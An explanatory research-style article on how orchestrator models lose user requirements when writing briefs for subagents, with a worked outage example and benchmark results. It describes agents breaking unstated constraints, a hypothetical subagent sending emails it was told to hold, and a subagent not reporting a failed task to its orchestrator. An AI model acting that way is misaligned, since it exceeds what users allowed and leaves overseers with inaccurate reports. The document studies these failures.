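# Underspecified instructions when one AI model writes prompts for another

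## What happens when one model writes instructions for another

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. The orchestrator receives the user's request, divides the work and writes instructions for the other agents, called subagents. Each subagent carries out one part of the work, and the instructions written for it are its brief.

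The user normally writes only to the orchestrator, so a subagent works from the orchestrator's version of what the user wants. The user's intent includes everything they would require of the result and of how it is produced, stated or not. The orchestrator can leave out some of these requirements, and the subagent usually has no other source to check.

Coding agents widely supported this arrangement by March 2026, according to the programmer Willison (2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which had instructions to check with the lead if a task was unclear.

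Models sometimes delegate work without the user asking them to. At OpenAI's "Ultra" setting, ChatGPT can hand suitable work to subagents on its own initiative. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, also from Anthropic, includes advice for sessions that start more subagents than the task needs.

### Why systems delegate

Much of the reason for delegating to a subagent is limited context. A model's context window holds all the text it can take into account at one time, including standing instructions, the conversation, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes two problems with a full window. "Context pollution" is when logs and search results bury the useful information, and "context rot" is when performance declines as less relevant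 detail accumulates. A subagent reads such material in its own window and returns a summary. In an Anthropic walkthrough that the podcast OCDevel relays, a research subagent read about 6,100 tokens of files (a token is a word or a piece of one) and returned 420.

Subagents can also work at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. Part of that gain probably comes from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

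Subagents also allow specialisation and can save money, because each can have its own instructions, a smaller set of tools and a different model. A code reviewer with read-only tools, for example, cannot damage the code it reviews. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends sending some tasks to faster, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku.

Whether using subagents helps depends on the task. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that across several enterprise deployments, a single agent that loaded packages of instructions when needed frequently did better than a design with subagents, and often cost less. The article recommends subagents where an overfull context measurably hurts performance, where tasks can run in parallel in context windows that can be discarded afterwards, or where a single agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

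### One task, step by step

Suppose a manager at an online service writes to an AI assistant after an outage: "Get me a list of the customers hit by Tuesday's outage so that we can draft apologies. Leave out the test accounts, and don't send anything yet." The assistant can query the customer database and use the company's email system. Earlier in the session, it read in an incident report that the outage lasted from 09:10 to 11:40.

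The assistant is the orchestrator here. Its context contains the manager's message, the incident report and whatever else the two have discussed. It decides to give the database search to a subagent and writes this brief:

> Find every customer with a failed login on Tuesday. Return names and email addresses in a table, for apology emails. Skip test accounts where possible.

Most people would wave that through.

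In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator sends the brief as a string of text in a call to a tool named Agent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes this string as the only content that passes from the orchestrator to the subagent, and advises putting any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs directly into it. The subagent starts with a fresh context that contains its own system prompt (the standing instructions for its role), the brief, its tool definitions and, usually, the project's instruction file. It does not have the orchestrator's conversation, earlier tool results or system prompt.

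The subagent would normally receive the manager's ban on sending automatically if it is in the project's instruction file, but a ban given only in the conversation reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator repeats it. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents start without the file, however, and Anthropic tells users to restate any rule that these subagents must follow.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a similar system for writing computer-checked mathematics, in which a subagent acts only on the instructions, notes, files and model that the orchestrator gives it. Some notes list statements already known to be false, with their counterexamples. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, reproduces orchestration rules that require every brief to be self-contained but pass tools and workspace permissions to the subagent by default. This is awkward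 for the outage task, because the subagent can get access to the email system automatically but won't be told that using it is forbidden unless a model includes that in the brief. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, though sharing context has its own drawbacks.

The subagent now queries the database, perhaps several times, and writes a table. Its queries and intermediate results stay in its own context window, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator, which may shorten it again before the manager sees it. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists source links, qualifiers and open questions as the first things lost in repeated summaries. This is a teacher's rule of thumb, but it fits the outage case, where a table may have no place for a qualifier such as "could not identify all test accounts".

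The last step is to check the result. The orchestrator still has the manager's message, so it could compare the table with the original request, but the table is only a column of names. The customers whom the query missed are not in it, and a test account can look like any other row. Systems handle this step in very different ways. The grading guide in *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, rewards a model for comparing its helpers' outputs with one another rather than trusting one blindly. Claude Code attaches a header to each report, stating that any claim of approval inside it carries no authority from the user. In the Fermat project, a grader checked each submitted proof, and formal statements fixed in advance what the agents had to prove, whereas no formal statement defines "hit by the outage."

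### Goal, context and constraints

Sorting the information in a task makes it easier to trace what happened to it. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide for people writing prompts for Codex, recommends that a prompt include a goal, context, constraints and a "Done when" item. The goal is what the user wants changed or built. Context is the relevant material, such as files, documents, examples and error messages. Constraints are the standards, safety requirements and conventions that the work has to follow. In delegation, the constraints that deserve most attention are those that forbid an action or require approval for it. "Done when" states what must be true before the work counts as complete.

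For briefs in particular, Anthropic asks for an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The UT Austin slides call nearly the same four fields a contract, and include a budget and a stopping rule under boundaries. The simpler division into goal, context and constraints is enough to show what the orchestrator did to the manager's request.

| Kind of information | In the orchestrator's context | In the brief | Change |
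|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Customers hit by the outage | Customers with a failed login | Adds a criterion |
| Context | The outage ran from 09:10 to 11:40 | "On Tuesday" | Omits the hours |
| Constraint | Leave out the test accounts | "Skip test accounts where possible" | Softens a condition |
| Constraint | Send nothing yet | Nothing | Omits a ban |

Each change can cause a mistake. The list omits a customer whose automatic data export failed at ten o'clock, because that customer never tried to log in. It includes another who mistyped a password at eight in the evening, who then gets a puzzling apology. "Where possible" turns a condition into a preference, so a subagent that finds no quick way to recognise test accounts can leave them in and still comply with the brief. A subagent would probably stop after making the table, but it might also send the apology emails, because the brief mentions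 them without any instruction to wait and the subagent may have a tool for sending them.

No part of the system would have caught these changes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemaClaw* that the interface between orchestrator and subagent is fundamentally a prompt, so correct specification depends on the orchestrator's writing rather than on a typed contract. Ordinary software has typed contracts between its parts, so a function that needs a date will reject a call without one, whereas a subagent accepts any text as input.

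Models have become better at writing instructions for each other. In 2025 Anthropic described early briefs as bare as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In September of that year Willison (2025) judged the leading models competent at writing prompts for themselves and each other, though he called this a hunch from anecdotal evidence. The *SwarmBench* guide still lists vague roles such as "check this" among common failures. The outage brief, by contrast, has an objective and an output format and reads like the work of a competent writer, which is partly why its gaps are hard to see.

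### Underspecification and what it is not

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together leave several readings open, only some of which match the actions the user intended. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. "Handle" could equally have meant rejecting the request, notifying the user or asking for confirmation.

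Their definition concerns a user and an agent, but it also applies to an orchestrator and a subagent. Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on the context of whoever reads it. "On Tuesday" is adequate for a model that has the incident report in its context window, but it leaves the hours open for a subagent that has never seen the report. An orchestrator can therefore write a brief that is complete given its own context but underspecified for the subagent.

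Ambiguity differs from underspecification. She and her colleagues treat it as a property of language, in that a word or sentence can have more than one meaning. "Account" may mean a single login in one department and a whole client company in another. If the database has only one table of accounts, the context makes the meaning clear, and the brief is not underspecified on that point. A brief can also be underspecified without being ambiguous. "For apology emails" contains no word with a double meaning, but it leaves unclear whether the subagent should list addresses, draft messages or send them.

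Sometimes the instruction was clear and the model did not follow it. She and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls a payment tool and sends Daniel the money. The request already included every fact the agent needed. The equivalent in the outage task is a subagent that is told to exclude every account with a test label and returns a table full of them.

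A subagent can also fail because it lacks the ability to do the task, which is a separate problem from underspecification. Anthropic's 2025 article mentions an agent that searches the web for information that exists only in Slack, a workplace chat service, and calls it "doomed from the start". A subagent without access to the login records would be in the same position, no matter how good its brief was. The orchestrator may have chosen the wrong worker or the wrong tools, and rewording the task will not help.

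The "failed login" criterion doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. The manager's word "hit" was underspecified because it could cover people who were locked out, lost data or merely noticed slow pages. The orchestrator picked one reading and passed it down as though the manager had chosen it. The brief made the question look settled, so the subagent had little reason to ask about it. A subagent in this position can do exactly what its brief requires and still return the wrong list. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of delegated web search, documents errors of this kind.

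Any of these failures can produce a bad list of customers, so the list alone may not show which one occurred. Zhu and colleagues note that when a delegated task fails, someone has to reconstruct the whole chain of reasoning to work out whether the fault lay in how the work was divided, how the subagent carried it out or the handoff between them. The handoff is recorded in the brief. Someone who has both the brief and the orchestrator's context can check whether a capable worker, given only that brief and the right tools, would have known what the orchestrator wanted. A worker given the outage brief would not have known, and neither would a stronger subagent.

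## How much intent a written instruction can carry

A stronger subagent could not have repaired the outage brief. This is easy to prove for one of its gaps, the failure to say whether to send the apology emails yet. Suppose one manager writes, as before, that nothing should go out yet, while another wants the apologies sent as soon as the list is ready. If the orchestrator writes the same brief for both, the subagent cannot tell which manager it is working for, so whether it sends the emails or waits, it will be wrong for one of them.

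### The upper limit

Let U be the user's intent, X everything the orchestrator knows, B the brief and Y the subagent's output. The mutual information I(U;B) measures, in bits, how much reading the brief reduces uncertainty about the intent. If the two managers are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about what the user wants regarding sending, and reading the brief they share removes none of it.

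Now suppose that the orchestrator writes the brief from X alone, and that the subagent works from B alone. Intent then reaches the output along a single chain, U → X → B → Y, and a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;B) ≤ I(U;X)

However capable the subagent is, its output cannot reliably reflect more of the user's intent than the brief contains, and the brief cannot contain more than the orchestrator knew. The subagent may sometimes guess correctly, but over many tasks its guesses cannot be more accurate than the best guess the brief supports.

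Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between language models. They prove that an agent with the full context need never do worse than one that receives only a message, because it could write the same message to itself and apply the same rule to get an answer. They also compared single agents with multi-agent systems, using Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require several facts in sequence. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, a single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest.

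A message can be true and still carry nothing useful. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent can honestly report a 50% chance of a match, but the two reports together don't show whether the connectors match, whereas naming the connectors does. In 60 such test cases, the best way of combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60. The outage brief has a similar flaw, because it gives a conclusion ("failed login") instead of the hours of the outage.

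When it writes, the orchestrator also has to realise which facts matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes chains of agents that pass short notes to their successors. Early agents leave out observations whose importance only becomes clear later, when those observations are no longer available. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the agents wrote each note from the full record instead, still limited to 300 characters, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of what they had lost in the hardest-hit test worlds.

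So far this section has covered what information a model has, but a model given a lot of information may use it badly. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on ContextBench, a benchmark that involves finding relevant code. Alone, the model chose both the right target and the right action in 63.3% of steps. This fell to 29.4% when it was given a larger model's entire context, and rose to 77.5% when it was given a short message from the larger model instead. But on ToolSandbox, where the small model already scored 88.9% alone, short messages lowered its score to 65.3%.

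Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use this weakness to argue for delegation. The theorems that favour a single agent assume that its accuracy does not fall as its context fills up. *PACE* (2026) states the same condition, and also that both sides use the same total number of reasoning tokens. Anchan and Sen had a model reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step, and measured separately how much accuracy it lost to a long context and how much to a handoff. From those measurements they predicted that splitting the work would become more accurate than using a single agent at about ten transactions. Splitting was more accurate at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they ran no other lengths, so the predicted crossover remains untested.

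Giving a subagent less context seems a worse tradeoff when it leaves out a ban than when it leaves out a ledger. A single model with the manager's whole conversation in its context might overlook the ban on sending, but a subagent that never received the ban can't find it by reading more carefully.

### Ways around the brief

A brief can leave out what the subagent already knows. The outage brief, for example, asks for a table without explaining what a table is. This shared background reduces the intent the brief has to convey, so the inequality still holds.

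Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, calculate how much longer a message must be when the writer and reader share background imperfectly. A writer who knows exactly what a reader expects can give the most likely messages the shortest codes. If the reader's probability for any message may differ from the writer's by a factor of up to α, error-free communication needs about 2 log₂ α additional bits in the worst case. That is about 6 bits for a factor of 8 and about 20 bits for a factor of 1,000. These figures are for an ideal code, which English is not, but they are still surprisingly low. They also assume that the writer knows how large α might be and lengthens the message accordingly. An orchestrator that has just read an incident report can easily fail to do this and write as though its reader had read the report too.

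The inequality stops applying to the brief if the subagent has another source of information about the user's intent, such as the manager's original message or evidence in its working environment. For example, a table of incidents in the customer database would give the subagent the hours of the outage, but not the ban on sending.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, formalize the value of such a route. They split the risk of a wrong decision into the lowest risk achievable with the available information and the excess that comes from using that information poorly. Thinking longer about the same reports can reduce only the excess, while opening a source record can lower the minimum. Chu and Shen saw the excess shrink this way when they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form. The model answered 22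 of 25 questions about the table correctly, and all 25 once it had more room to reason.

Ao and colleagues also give a condition for acting safely without looking anything else up: at least one action must be correct in every situation the available information leaves open. They are discussing records of available service providers, but the condition also makes sense for intent. No single action satisfies both of the managers above. Returning the list without sending the emails is still the better choice for a subagent in doubt, because the impatient manager can send them a minute later, whereas the cautious manager could not recall emails that had already gone out.

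An agent can also ask for the information it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and the other needs a single entry. If the table has 64 entries and its holder doesn't know which one the other agent needs, it must send on the order of 64 bits to answer reliably. If the other agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the reply takes one. With 64 tokens to spend, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases after a question and only 74 without one. A more compact code for the table removed the difference, so asking helps most when sending the whole table takes many tokens. It also helps only if the agent knows which entry it needs.

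### Why no instruction covers every contingency

Even an orchestrator with unlimited space would leave things out. *Being a Long Prompter*, a post from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), argues that if the program an agent writes gets longer while the prompt stays the same length, the agent must be deciding the additional details itself. Some of those details do not matter to the user, but others do, and the user either did not bother to write them down or had not yet realized they mattered.

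Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the wishes of the person hiring it. They then collect the reasons why nobody writes one:

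1. The people drafting a contract fail to foresee some of the circumstances that will matter.
2. Working out and writing down terms for the circumstances they do foresee takes effort, and at some point the effort costs more than the gap would.
3. Nobody can describe some conditions unambiguously, or check afterwards at reasonable cost whether they held.
4. Some decisions are better left until more information arrives.

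*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) concludes that contracts are routinely incomplete, and that the reward functions used to train AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

The premises do not all apply equally well to briefs. The second applies least well, because a model can write another thousand words with almost no effort, although the subagent then has to read and obey them. The third applies directly to a phrase like "hit by the outage", and the fourth is often a good reason to let a subagent use its judgement. There is some direct evidence for the first. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents negotiating contracts in plain language failed to include contingencies that the language allowed them to express.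 The models either overlooked these terms or chose not to add them.

The argument shows that gaps will exist, but not that they will do damage. The usual reply is that good defaults fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves give the standard example. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms walks around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term about not breaking things. Today's language models have absorbed a good deal of law and custom from training data, so the reply is stronger now than in 2018.

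In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well readers could infer a missing contract term. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described a dispute that depended on it and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work and the rest to the wording of each contract.

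That is an impressive result for defaults, but the models were nearly perfect only when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time. They also made the same errors. In a dispute over surplus plastic bottles, 84 runs answered the main question correctly, but all of them missed a follow-up about the price. Of those, 81 gave the same wrong answer, so asking several models for a second opinion would not have exposed the mistake.

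The test was also easier for the models than delegation is. Each model had the rest of the contract, an indication that a term was missing and roughly where, and a list of options that included the right answer. A subagent with the three-sentence outage brief gets no sign that a ban is missing. Arbel and Hoffman point out that parties occasionally leave a term out because they could not agree on it. Similarly, a manager may not have decided whether slow pages count as being "hit", in which case there is no intent for a default to recover.

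Defaults, then, are good at supplying what most users would want. A brief most needs to state the ways in which this user differs.

### Ten requirements

Leaving a few requirements out of a brief can make a fully correct result unlikely. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the brief states six of them. If the subagent meets each stated requirement 95% of the time and guesses each unstated one correctly 40% of the time, with each outcome independent of the others, the chance that it meets all ten is 0.95⁶ × 0.40⁴, or about 1.9%.

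| Brief | Average number met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Six stated at 95%, four guessed at 40% | 7.3 | 1.9% |
| Ten stated at 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| Ten stated at 85% | 8.5 | 20% |

The last row shows what happens if a longer list makes the subagent less likely to follow each requirement. The results are much worse, but the full list still does far better than the partial one, and it would keep its advantage until compliance fell to about 67% per requirement.

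All of these rates are invented, and the chances of meeting all ten requirements assume that failures are independent. If a subagent that misses one requirement tends to miss the others on the same occasions, the chance in the first row could be as high as 40%. The averages would stay the same. A system that meets an average of 7.3 requirements out of ten scores fairly well when the scorecard gives partial credit, even if it almost never delivers what the user wanted.

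### Unstated requirements in practice

Two studies provide measured rates. Both altered prompts sent to a model without an orchestrator, so they show what a model does with an incomplete instruction. The results should also apply to subagents, which are models acting on text too. The studies cannot show how often an orchestrator writes an incomplete brief or which parts it omits. "What the delegating model leaves out" covers those questions.

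Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of its task's requirements, and automatic checks covered all 20. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced.

Their best-known figure, 41.1%, is the share of cases in which a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It is not the chance that a model guesses any given requirement correctly. On average, leaving a requirement unstated lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. The 40% in the calculation above is therefore an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for requirements as ordinary as these. If the subagent instead meets each of the four unstated requirements 72.4% of the time (95% minus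 22.6 points), the chance of meeting all ten rises to about 20%. A full list does no better if the subagent meets each requirement only 85% of the time.

When requirements were left unstated, the models still reached the 98% standard in 70.7% of cases for formatting requirements, but in only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather when it is relevant. Many of the constraints in a brief are conditional too, such as "don't send anything until I've approved it".

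Accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as accuracy on stated ones. When Yang and colleagues switched to a different version of GPT-4o or Llama 3, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly double the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Delegation involves both kinds of change, because the orchestrator writes a new brief each time and the company running the system may replace the subagent's model.

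Adding requirements to a prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one, which limits how much a prompt writer can fix by stating everything. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but compliance also fell for others with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Current models can probably handle longer lists, but presumably still have a limit.

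Two off-the-shelf prompt optimisers, which automatically rewrite a prompt to improve its results, produced small gains on two tasks and a small loss on travel advice. Yang and colleagues then built two optimisers that took individual requirements into account. One rewrote the prompt using a separate check for each requirement. The other searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left out those the model would follow anyway, which cut the prompt's length by more than 40%. Together they raised accuracy by 4.8 points on average, although the gain on travel advice was under one point.

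Both methods need a list of the requirements and a way to check each one. A company that runs the same prompt thousands of times can justify preparing these, but an orchestrator writing a one-off brief usually has neither. Having the complete list would already solve much of the problem.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use tools, which is closer to the work a subagent does. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and used seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. Every combination of task version,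 model and harness ran three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

A run counted as complete if it produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the full version, including any the agent had never seen. Success required both. The last column of the table is an estimate of what success would have been if users had answered the agents' questions.

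| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
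| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points. Unclear constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1. Unclear context cut completion by about 51 points and added the most tokens, 66,600 in an average run. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used some of those tokens to locate and compare possible data sources.

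The bottom row matters most for delegation. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but every run that finished had broken a rule. Someone who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong, whereas a missing goal tends to leave the work visibly unfinished.

The 4.7% figure depends on how Huang and colleagues built the tasks. They deliberately supplied tools that reached protected information or acted outside the constraints, so an agent unaware of a rule could easily break it. Without such tools, more runs would comply by accident. Violations of a rule the agent never received still count here, because the rule was part of the user's intent and this section is about how much of that intent survives. They would be an unfair basis for judging the agent itself.

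Good performance on complete instructions did not predict good performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five when Huang and colleagues averaged success rates across the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average, at 24.8%. A developer who chooses a subagent by its score on a well-specified benchmark may choose the wrong one for incomplete briefs.

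The last column contains estimates because Huang and colleagues recorded which runs included a question to the user but never answered the questions. For each of those runs, they replaced the actual result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimates are probably generous, because this method assumes that an answer would supply all the missing information and that the agent would then work as if it had known it from the start. The section "Asking a human: clarification and approval" covers experiments in which agents receive real answers.

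Even on generous assumptions, questions would raise success by 24.1 points when the goal is missing but by only 3.2 points when the constraints are. No run with missing constraints succeeded unaided, so the 3.2-point gain implies that only about 4% of those runs asked anything, if they asked on tasks of average difficulty. An agent can hardly fail to notice that it has no goal, but it may overlook a missing constraint because the task still looks complete.

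The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification even more than the choice of model did. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. In a delegated task, the subagent could often ask the orchestrator, which still has the manager's message in its context and could answer at once. But the subagent would first have to suspect that the message contained something it hadn't been told.

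## What the delegating model leaves out

In the experiments with incomplete prompts, researchers chose which information to remove. An orchestrator makes a similar choice whenever it writes a brief, usually without any sign that it is choosing. An omission is a requirement, or a fact needed to meet one, that the brief leaves out. Information the subagent already knows or can easily look up doesn't count, because leaving it out does no harm.

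A requirement can disappear at three points between the user and the result. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) calls these losses an elicitation gap, a handoff loss and an implementation error.

| Loss | Orchestrator's context | Brief | Example from the outage task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | Requirement missing | Requirement missing | The orchestrator never asks what the manager means by "hit" |
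| Handoff loss | Requirement present | Requirement missing | The brief leaves out the ban on sending |
| Implementation error | Requirement present | Requirement present | The brief says to exclude test accounts, and the subagent lists them anyway |

The three losses need different repairs. An elicitation gap calls for a question to the user, and a handoff loss calls for a better brief. An implementation error isn't an omission, and it calls for a better subagent or another attempt. The section "What the delegating model adds" covers briefs that contain wrong details the user never gave, and "How limits and permissions weaken in a handoff" covers prohibitions that weaken or vanish when a model summarises a handoff, as in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026).

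Some experiments rule out elicitation gaps by design. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, where each agent could use only the tools assigned to its role. For tasks that changed company records, they checked that the user's instruction contained every value the agents would need, so if a value later went missing, the agents had lost it. Yu and colleagues still list delegating and transferring context among the main weaknesses of the models they tested.

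### Why the writer misjudges the reader

A model has trouble spotting omissions in its own brief because it rereads the brief with everything else still in its context. The orchestrator in the outage task, for example, reads "on Tuesday" as meaning from 09:10 to 11:40. People have the same trouble, which economists named the curse of knowledge in 1989. Someone who knows a fact finds it hard to predict the judgement of someone who doesn't.

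Language models can correctly identify what someone else knows and still fail to act on it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that most models answered correctly when asked what a fictional character could know, but used information the character did not have when speaking as that character. The parallel with delegation is only partial, because these models revealed too much, whereas an orchestrator that omits something reveals too little.

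*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write briefs. It gave 33 models a list of subagent roles, such as coder and reviewer, and a shuffled set of 7 to 13 pieces of information. In one version of the task, the model only had to say which pieces each role needed, and in the other it had to write the briefs. A model that does well on the first version and badly on the second can identify what the subagents need but doesn't put it in their briefs.

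| Model | Needed information assigned to the right roles | Needed information included in the briefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 63.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 fits that description, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went wrong at the earlier step of deciding what each role needed. The program scored the briefs by looking for distinctive phrases from each piece of information. It agreed with human labels in 99.4% of 716 checks, but Sun and colleagues warn that it can reject a good paraphrase, so some of Sonnet 5's drop may reflect rewording rather than missing information.

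Even with the best figures in the table, a model can often leave something out. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of ten requirements, a model that includes each of ten pieces 94% of the time will include all ten only 54% of the time.

Models often failed to pass on background that several roles needed. On average across 27 models, they left it out for 12% to 45% of the roles that needed it, depending on the role and how the team was organised. In nine of the ten team layouts, reviewers lacked the background more often than the workers whose output they checked. A reviewer without it may approve work that contradicts it. Some models also put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so a subagent would see the instruction only after opening it.

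Sun and colleagues had three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) list what each subagent needed, and why, before writing the briefs. None produced more error-free sets of briefs as a result. But they had produced error-free sets in under 3% of cases without the list, so this is weak evidence about stronger models. The benchmark also scores only the briefs, which no subagent acted on, so it doesn't measure how much damage the omissions would have done.

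In *Emergence* (Baek, Liu and Ukpong, 2025), a leader with a map of a simulated home guided a follower towards an object. The follower could see only two metres ahead. In one run, the leader saw an apple on a table five metres away and told the follower to move forward, but the follower was facing a wall and walked into it.

The leader saw the target in 35% of 100 tasks, but the pair reached it in only 17%. A single agent with full vision succeeded in only 16% of tasks, which suggests that moving around the home was difficult even with nobody to instruct. That makes it hard to accept Baek and colleagues' explanation that communication caused the difference. The leader gave about as many instructions in failed runs as in successful ones (26 and 24 on average), but the follower asked twice as many questions in successful runs (2.0 against 1.0). This is a correlation from a small test in which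 one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both parts, but it fits the idea that a reader can notice gaps that the writer can't.

An orchestrator could also correct its briefs if subagents told it what went wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, an orchestrator told a subagent to get GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website. The attempt failed, but the subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only to a limited extent.

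### What the builder never asked

*AppSci-Bench*, published in November 2026, measures elicitation gaps and handoff losses. One model must build an AI agent for a business in one of seven areas, including reviewing supplier invoices, making slides and checking contracts against company policy. A second model plays the business user. It has the policy documents and success criteria, but it describes the task only broadly and reveals details when asked. The benchmark then runs the submitted agent on data the builder has not seen.

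For each task, Srivastava and colleagues list the points the builder should learn from the user. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of them, the highest rate of the seven models tested, ahead of Kimi K3 at 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%. Human participants, two for each task, obtained 83%.

The people asked the simulated user more questions than the models did, typically over 20, and kept asking new ones as they worked, whereas the models tended to ask first and then build. The models had turns to spare, since half of Opus 5's builds used 15 or fewer of the 40 allowed, including turns spent on questions. The conditions were not identical, because the people had a soft limit of four hours rather than three and could use Claude Code.

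The builder can learn some requirements only by asking the user. In the invoice task, the builder's sample data contain no examples of several kinds of fault, and only the user can explain the rule for flagging an invoice. Both human participants obtained 92% of the required points, and their agents scored 0.99 out of 1, while agents built by Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72. But in the contract-checking task (called "compliance review" in the benchmark), both participants obtained every required point and their agents scored only 0.66 and 0.43.

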